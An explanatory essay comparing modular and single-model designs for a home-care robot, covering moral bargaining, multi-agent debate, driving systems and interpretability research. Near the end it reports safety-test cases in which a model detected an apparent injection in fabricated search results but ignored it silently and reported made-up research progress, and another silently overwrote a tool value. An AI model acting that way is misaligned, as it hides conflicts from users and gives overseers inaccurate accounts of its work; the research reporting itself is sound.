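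Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose choosing the option that an imagined parliament would choose, where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. Their preferred version uses proportional chances voting, in which an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning. This gives a theory's delegates a reason to offer the others a compromise even if they hold 60% of the seats, because they might lose. Under majority rule, they could ignore the others. A care robot shouldn't use a lottery to decide whether to risk giving a double dose, so a designer would have to remove unacceptable options before the vote.

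In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023) treat the decision as a negotiation between parts of one agent, each committed to a different theory. They use a version of the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the option a with the highest value of

N(a) = Πᵢ (uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^cᵢ

Here uᵢ(a) is how good option a is according to theory i, dᵢ is how good the outcome would be if the parties failed to agree, and cᵢ is the credence in the theory. Every party must do at least as well as it would without an agreement. The scores below are invented. Both values have equal credence, so the exponents don't affect the order and the table leaves them out. If the parties fail to agree, they toss a coin between handing over the tablets and withholding them, which is worth 5 to each side.

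| Option | Respecting her decision | Avoiding harm | Sum | Product of gains over 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the tablets | 10 | 0 | 10 | No agreement |
| Withhold them until morning | 0 | 10 | 10 | No agreement |
| Search the floor, then discuss it | 6 | 9 | 15 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Call a pharmacist with her | 7 | 8 | 15 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

The robot makes the call. If the first column were multiplied by 100, handing over the tablets would have the highest sum, but the call would still have the highest product. Unlike Silicon Coppelia's weighted total, bargaining therefore doesn't need a common unit for autonomy and harm. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) addresses the same difficulty for agents that learn from rewards. In its approach, ethical theories compete inside a single agent, because their reward functions may not be comparable in scale.

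The result depends heavily on what happens without an agreement. If the robot withholds the tablets in that case, avoiding harm already has a score of 10, and every other option would lower it. Bargaining then changes nothing, and the designer has in effect given that value a veto. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves also leave open whether bargaining is better than maximising expected moral value with a suitable method for comparing theories. The quality of a parliament's decisions also depends on its members. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which discusses using an automated parliament to steer AI agents, warns that it wouldn't guarantee a good outcome for people, since a utilitarian delegation might want to replace them.

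### Letting the modules debate

Modules built on language models can also use multi-agent debate to reconcile conflicts. In its usual form, several models answer a question independently, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. After a few rounds, a majority vote decides the final answer.

Theories differ on whether debate between agents should help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes two accounts from 2025. Hu and colleagues proved that debate can beat a majority vote under certain assumptions. Choi and colleagues showed that if the agents are symmetrical and only update on each other's answers, their expected confidence in the correct answer doesn't change. The accounts differ in whether anything moves the agents towards the correct answer. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reports that training can do this by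 making agents better at criticising what they read. According to *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate helps only if at least one agent proposes the correct answer and the final step checks the proposals instead of counting them.

Without such help, the gains are small. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, comparing debate among three copies of a model with the same number of rounds of solitary reflection. Debate improved accuracy over the initial vote by 1.2 percentage points for two of the models and by 0.5 points for the third, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than after reflection.

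They also estimated how many independent voters the three agents were worth:

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. With ρ = 0 the group counts as three voters, and with ρ = 1 as one. On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate reduced n to between 1.02 and 1.07, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. By then, unanimity was worth little more than a single opinion.

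Using different models doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven companies judge whether pieces of code were correct. One round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Nearly all the changed verdicts (96.3%) moved towards the majority verdict the judges had seen. But the majority's influence can't be the whole explanation, because asking each judge to reconsider on its own produced about four fifths of the rise in unanimity. These figures cover only the 291 of the 600 pieces of code for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, and those pieces were easier than average.

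The lost disagreement had been useful for spotting errors. Before the debate, at least one judge had dissented from two thirds of the panel's wrong verdicts, but by the third round every wrong verdict was unanimous. Shu also replaced one judge's vote with the result of running tests on the code. This corrected the panel in 8 of 2,037 trials before the debate, but never changed the outcome afterwards. A robot should therefore run its formal checks before its modules see one another's answers, and keep a record of the first answers.

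Debate can help most when the majority is wrong. If the majority is right, a vote already gives the correct answer, and debate can only make it wrong. Suppose the initial majority is right 80% of the time, and debate corrects 15% of wrong majorities but overturns 3% of right ones. Accuracy then rises by 0.2 × 0.15 − 0.8 × 0.03, or 0.6 percentage points. Consistent with this, *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when some agents were given false information, debate was no better than voting if one agent was misinformed, but up to 24 points better for two of the models if most were. Models vary widely in their ability to escape a wrong majority. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of such cases and its smaller Lite version in only 3.6%.

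Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a model of when a correct minority can win. An agent whose private answer differs from the visible majority goes along with the majority with probability c, the withholding rate. After doing so, it adopts that answer privately with probability a. Agents that do voice their own answer may reconsider when they see dissent, and γ is the net rate at which this leads them to the right answer. A small correct minority grows if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, which means that c must be below

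c* = γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the threshold c* is about 0.55. If a rises to 0.9, c* falls to 0.40. In tests on nine language models, discussion helped less the further the withholding rate rose above this threshold. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding. But encouraging dissent isn't always enough. When Mansuri and colleagues forced four models to state their private answers, only one improved.

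Most of these experiments give every agent the same question and evidence, but a robot's modules observe different things. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests agents that hold different facts, using a set of 65 problems called HiddenBench. In each problem, the facts known to every agent favour a wrong answer, and each agent also has a fact of its own that helps reveal the right one. Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The agents in groups tended to discuss what they all knew and to agree too early.

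On 18 of the problems, groups of GPT-4.1 agents improved from 3.7% to 92.6% when each agent had to disclose all its facts at the start. A lighter procedure reached 80.0%. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and voted. In the tablet case, before either module gave a verdict on the dose, the perception module would report an empty compartment and a poor view of the floor, and the language module would report her exact words.

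The arguments may also be more useful to a person than to another model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of technical questions. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer. Among the language-model judges, GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 apparently got worse. When the robot refers a dispute to a nurse, it should probably give her the best case for each side, not just its own recommendation.

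### Deadlock and oscillation

An agent is in deadlock when its rules prevent it from reaching any decision. One cause is requiring too much agreement. List and Pettit show that a group judging k propositions can avoid contradictions by accepting only those supported by more than (k − 1)/k of the voters. For the three propositions "due", "safe" and "bring", the threshold is more than two thirds, so all three modules must agree. No answer in the table has that much support, so the robot would reach no conclusion on any of the three propositions.

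Modules can also wait for one another in a circle. Suppose the ethics module won't approve any arm movement until the perception module confirms that the dose is due, and the perception module can't confirm this until the arm turns the dispenser towards the camera. A designer can break the circle by pre-approving harmless ways of gathering evidence.

In oscillation, the agent keeps deciding but never finishes anything, like Winfield's wavering rescue robot. The usual cure is to require a margin before the agent changes its mind:

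switch from a to b only if U(b) − U(a) > δ

where U is the estimated value of an option. If going to the telephone and staying beside the user both have scores of around 0.5 that vary by 0.03, a margin of 0.1 keeps the robot on its course. Too large a margin would make it continue after the situation had really changed, so an urgent alarm should bypass the rule.

Beliefs can oscillate too. If one module holds "taken" and another "not taken", and each adopts the other's answer at the same moment, they swap answers and still disagree. Taking turns, as the planner and executor do in ConPAct, prevents this.

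A limit on rounds prevents endless discussion, but the deadline should come from the task. If the user can safely take her dose until 10:00 and reaching a pharmacist may take 15 minutes, the robot has to start calling by 9:45. The designer also has to specify what happens at the deadline. MAP's rule for puzzles is to go ahead with the last rejected proposals, which would be dangerous with medicine.

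### What a safe default requires

A safe default is what the robot does if it can't settle a conflict in time. The default must not depend on the disputed belief, and it should leave as many options open as possible. Withholding the tablets meets both requirements for a while, since the robot can bring them an hour later but can't take back a dose she has swallowed.

Doing nothing isn't always safe, however. Stopping is sensible for a robot in an empty hallway, but not while it is supporting a person on the stairs. With the earlier probabilities, withholding a dose has the lower expected harm only if missing it would do less than about 170 units of harm (63/0.37). That harm depends on the medicine, so a pharmacist should specify in advance, for each one, what to do when nobody knows whether the patient has taken it.

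The default should also bring in someone who can resolve the conflict, because waiting alone may leave it unresolved until morning. Until someone does, the robot should record the dose as "unknown". If it recorded "taken" because it had withheld the tablets, the next person to check the log would see no sign of a conflict, and the patient might miss her dose.

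## When does a single trained model do better than separate modules?

A modular agent can act only on information that passes through the interfaces between its modules. Suppose the robot's camera picks up a pale speck beside a table leg, and the speck might be a tablet. If the perception module can report only "full", "empty" or "uncertain" for each compartment, the planner gets no information about the speck. A single model that turns images and speech directly into actions has no such interface, so it could learn to go and look at the speck.

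To state this argument mathematically, let x be everything the robot senses, m = f(x) the message that perception sends, and g(m) the action the planner chooses. Since g(m) = g(f(x)), a single model that receives x could do anything the modular robot does. The best single model therefore can't be worse than the best modular one, and it will be better if f discards useful information. But this compares ideal systems. With limited training data, a single model that receives every pixel may learn to rely on irrelevant details, such as the colour of the tablecloth.

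Errors can also pass down a chain of modules. If each of three modules in a row is right 95% of the time, with independent errors that no later module corrects, all three are right in only about 86% of cases (0.95³).

End-to-end training, in which a whole system learns from its final output, can reduce both problems. Let L be the error in the robot's action a, and let θ be the adjustable numbers in its perception network. Training changes θ according to

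∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂a) (∂a/∂m) (∂m/∂θ)

so perception learns from the effects of its messages. If an engineer trained it separately, it might treat a missed spoon as no worse than a missed tablet. With end-to-end training, it improves most where its mistakes lead to wrong actions. The formula requires m to vary by small amounts, as a vector can. A message that jumps from "empty" to "full" doesn't tell training which way to adjust θ. Designers therefore often replace symbols with vectors, which people find much harder to read.

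### What developers of self-driving cars have found

Self-driving cars are the best-known test of this argument. The traditional design uses separate modules to detect objects, predict where they will go, and plan a path. An end-to-end system instead learns to turn sensor data into a path, much as Pomerleau's network turned camera images into steering.

In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, defended the end-to-end design with an example of birds on a road. A driver should wait for birds that are about to cross but go around birds that are just standing there. A list of objects with positions and speeds doesn't capture this difference well, whereas an end-to-end network can pass on whatever visual details turn out to matter.

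Jointly trained modules can still produce readable outputs. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, a driving system whose parts track vehicles, map lanes, forecast movements and plan a path. The parts exchange vectors, so training can adjust all of them in response to a planning error, but each part also produces an output that an engineer can inspect. UniAD outperformed earlier systems at forecasting and planning on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives.

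The planning result is less persuasive than it looks. Zhiqi Li and colleagues (2024) gave a simple network the car's speed and motion but no images, and it did about as well on the nuScenes planning measures as leading end-to-end systems. Most of the recorded drives go straight ahead, and the test only compares the planned path with the human driver's. A system can therefore score well while largely ignoring the road, much like the robot executor that ignored its plan.

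Simulations in which the car's choices affect what happens next are more informative. In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found that a planner made of hand-written rules beat learned planners in such a simulation. Learned planners have since improved, and the simulator supplied the positions of other road users. The comparison therefore didn't test how much information is lost between perception and planning, and that loss is the main argument for end-to-end training.

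In December 2025, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, described a compromise between a single trained model and separate modules. Its components exchange learned vectors and train together, but the system also produces explicit representations of objects and road features that can support safety checks. Neither Waymo's account nor Tesla's includes a controlled comparison of the two designs with the same sensors and data, so the accounts are good evidence of what developers have chosen but not of how much the choice improves driving.

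A readable output also doesn't guarantee that the planner uses it. A hybrid system may display a pedestrian while its planner relies only on the vectors. An erasure test like Xie and colleagues' could reveal this.

### One agent or several

Researchers have made better-controlled comparisons with language models. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of agent group on six sets of tasks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every design had the same tools and total computation.

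The table shows two of the group designs. In one, independent agents work without communicating, and a program joins their answers. In the other, an agent called the orchestrator hands out the work and combines the results. The last two columns give the change relative to one agent's success rate.

| Task | One agent's success | Independent agents | Agents with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
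| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Across all tasks and group designs, the average change was −0.3%, so the choice of task mattered far more than the number of agents. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third assesses operations. Crafting an item is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item in three turns. A group used separate agents for the recipe, the inventory and the crafting, although the first two jobs didn't need their own agents.

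The fixed budget probably made these losses larger, because messages between agents used up computation that a single agent could spend on the task. Groups with an orchestrator took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for one agent. Kim and colleagues estimate that ten agents would take about 157 turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the most efficient group for building web applications at about eight agents, but it measures how much text each agent uses, not whether the application works.

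Kim and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule correctly predicted whether groups would help in 94% of cases on the software and command-line tasks. However, the statistical evidence for it weakens after adjusting for there being only six sets of tasks, and there are exceptions. For example, agents that debated as equals did 6% better than one agent on office tasks, where one agent already succeeded 63% of the time.

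They report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text of each run, not how much more often the agents fail. On average, a single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, independent agents on 63.0%, and agents with an orchestrator on 53.7%. The two groups' failure rates were therefore only about 1.18 and 1.01 times the single agent's. The orchestrator seems to have contained the errors that independent work added, without making the group better than one agent.

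The study also measured how often agents contradicted each other. In successful runs, a median of 2.3% of the agents' text contradicted another agent's, compared with 8.1% in failed runs. The program counted two claims as contradictory if their similarity score was low enough, so it may have included claims that were about different things. Harder problems could also cause both contradictions and failures. Still, this simple count could be a useful warning sign of failure.

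### Why groups of agents fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied failed runs to find out what goes wrong in groups of agents. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they examined more than 200 records from seven systems and identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories.

| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.8% | An ambiguous prompt or a badly defined role |
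| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | A breakdown in communication |
| Verification | 21.3% | Nobody checks the result properly |

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a larger collection of more than 1,600 records from the same project. These percentages are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often groups fail or whether a single agent would have succeeded. The largest category includes problems that could also affect a single agent, such as ambiguous prompts. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has a similar limitation. It classifies communication problems only in runs that ended with a wrong answer, although successful groups may have many of the same problems.

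Verification failures most closely resemble the chain of errors described in the case against modules. In one example from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later agents in a chain produced a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. The interface between agents can also fail. *MASLab* (2025) analysed a system that required one agent to list the others in a fixed format. Formatting mistakes stopped the group from producing a final answer, and with a 14-billion-parameter model they accounted for 53% of wrong outputs on one set of general questions and 57% on a set of mathematics problems.

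Some of these problems may be hard to fix. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version of Cemri and colleagues' study, in which clearer roles and better orchestration weren't enough to fix them. Cemri and colleagues also expected that better models alone wouldn't be enough, because a badly organised group of capable agents can still fail. But better models can make a group unnecessary. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which the benefit of using several agents shrank as models improved.

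### How far this applies to specialised modules

These results apply only partly to a robot's modules. The agents in each of Kim and colleagues' main groups were language models from the same family with the same tools, and differed only in size and instructions, so dividing a task among them added messages but no new kind of evidence. A robot's dispenser log and camera provide different evidence, and a planner that loses access to either can't recover the missing evidence through more reasoning.

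The drawbacks of dividing work probably apply to more systems than the lack of benefit does. A perception module also has to compress what it knows into a message, which a planner can fail to check. Mixing models didn't help much in a preliminary test of 13 groups. With an orchestrator, mixed groups scored 12.6 percentage points lower than groups made entirely of the stronger model, and with debate they scored only 2 points higher. However, the weaker models were general models rather than specialists, and Kim and colleagues list robots among the cases they haven't tested.

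### Modules that form during training

A single trained model may also have specialised parts that nobody designed. Mahowald and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish between architectural and emergent modularity. Engineers create architectural modularity by joining separate components, such as a language model and a calculator it can call. Emergent modularity develops during training, when the data and objective lead parts of one network to specialise.

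In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for emergent modules in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated how much each neuron (a simple unit of the network) contributed to the difference, and kept the 0.1% that contributed most.

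Two tasks in the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different areas. To test whether the neurons mattered, the researchers replaced their activity with activity from the other problem in the pair. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same area, but by 2.5 points on tasks in different areas. When the researchers interfered with the language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but mostly kept their reasoning abilities.

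GPT-2, an older model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks, had separate neurons for language but no clear division among the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the finer division reflects the ability to solve the problems, not just differences in their vocabulary.

Emergent modules lack most of what makes built-in modules useful to an engineer. The specialised neurons for different areas are at the same depths in the network, with no defined messages between them. An engineer can't replace the physical reasoning neurons with a better set. The experiment also didn't test whether each group of neurons is encapsulated in Fodor's sense, so one area may still draw freely on information from another.

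### A shared workspace inside one model

Specialised parts of a network that work on the same problem need some way to share results. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude models have something like the workspace in Baars's theory of consciousness. They found it with the Jacobian lens, a technique that identifies the words a model's internal activity makes it more likely to produce, immediately or later.

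A language model processes each token in a series of stages and updates a vector at every stage. For stage s, the researchers calculated

J(s) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(s, t)

where h(s, t) is the vector for token t at stage s, and h(final, t′) is the last vector for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in the first vector affects the second. They averaged it over 1,000 texts to find the effects that hold in general and not just in one context. Multiplying a vector by J(s) and converting the result into scores for words gives a ranked list of what the model is ready to say.

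The list often contains words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. For example, when a model completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", "spider" appeared in the list along the way. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the activity with "ant", the answer changed to "6". In 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

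They also tested whether different processes read the same representation. When they swapped the representation of "France" for that of "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the basic swap succeeded 76 times and a stronger one 101 times. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, so the evidence for a shared format is uneven.

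The workspace is small, typically holding about 25 active word vectors and accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in it at once.

Much of the model's processing also bypasses the workspace. In one experiment, a model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model answered "Hugo" instead of "García Márquez". But it continued the passage in Spanish and still detected a French sentence the researchers had inserted. The model could therefore detect a mismatch without using the workspace's label for the language, so a monitor that reads only the workspace might miss some of what the model detects.

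The lens can directly identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it finds little readable content in roughly the first third of the network. It also lists words without the relations between them, so "taken", "camera" and "user" could appear together without showing who claimed what. The workspace has several of the functions in Baars's theory, but Gurnee and colleagues didn't show that the rest of the network consists of encapsulated modules.

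Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say that the study changed while they were reviewing it, partly in response to their questions. An independent article, *J-Space*, tries to reproduce a small example on an open model. Neither the review nor the article replaces a full replication.

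### Does a single model register its own conflicts?

A single model can register a conflict internally without mentioning it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer, using the option it hadn't preferred. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens readout of the model's internal activity. It was much weaker when they used the preferred option or a factual error instead, and in the version of the model that hadn't yet been trained to act as an assistant.

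The model's answers gave almost no sign of this conflict. In 88% of cases, it went on to argue for the option the researchers had imposed, and in nearly all the others it stopped. By contrast, it argued only 3% of the time for factual errors and for choices that clearly didn't fit another person's views. A conflict signal can therefore be present without leading to a correction. The researchers didn't remove the "BUT" signal to test whether it has any effect.

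That conflict was between a preference and words already in the text. There is less evidence about conflicts between sources of information. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results saying that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had apparently recognised a false source. But it ignored the results without warning the user and reported research progress it had made up. In another test, a tool returned a wrong value, and Claude Opus 4.6 replaced it with the correct one without telling the user. These are individual cases from safety tests, so they don't indicate how often a model detects contradictory sources or how often the lens shows the same words when there is no contradiction.

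A model may also resolve an ambiguity before any part of it can report the ambiguity. The researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. The model's activity reflected the blend in the early stages, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, it was usually close to what one country alone would produce. If something similar happened when the tablet robot's camera and the user disagreed, the later stages might contain a confident answer and little trace of the disagreement.

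Asking a model a direct question may bring information into its workspace. When a model had to continue a text with lines of a certain length, the number of characters per line guided its behaviour but appeared in the workspace only when the researchers asked for it. A designer could require the robot to state, before it acts, whether its sources disagree, though this would work only if the model had kept both sources' versions.

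Training might also make models more open about problems they detect. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work, then tested it without interruptions. On tasks where an agent had invented a software bug, the model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the ethical concepts from its workspace raised the score to 0.22. This is promising, but the test measured honesty about a fabrication, not detection of conflicting evidence.

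### Choosing between the designs

The better design depends on what the agent has to do and what its mistakes would cost.

| Consideration | Conditions that favour a single model | Conditions that favour separate modules |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Testing the final behaviour is enough | Someone has to find out which part went wrong |
| Replacement | The whole system changes together | Sensors or rules change often |
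| Speed | Messages between parts take too long | A small, fast part can act alone, as in stopping before a collision |
| Data | There are many recordings of the complete task | There is good data for each part but little for the whole task |
| Missed conflicts | Mistakes are cheap or reversible | Mistakes are dangerous, and another source can expose them |

A designer can also combine a jointly trained model with separate modules. The home-care robot could use one model for perception, language and planning, because these depend on details that are hard to fit into a fixed message. A separate module could check the dispenser's log before the robot hands over any medicine. That check needs very little information from the main model, so a narrow interface would lose almost nothing.

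Suppose that over 1,000 evenings, a robot run by a single trained model would miss four conflicts about a dose, while one with separate modules would miss only one but fail at 20 more ordinary tasks. If each ordinary failure does 1 unit of harm, the modules do less harm overall when a missed conflict does more than 20/3, or about 6.7, units. At the 100 units assumed earlier for a double dose, they prevent 300 units of harm and add 20. This assumes that the modules don't all make the same mistakes, as copies of one language model might.
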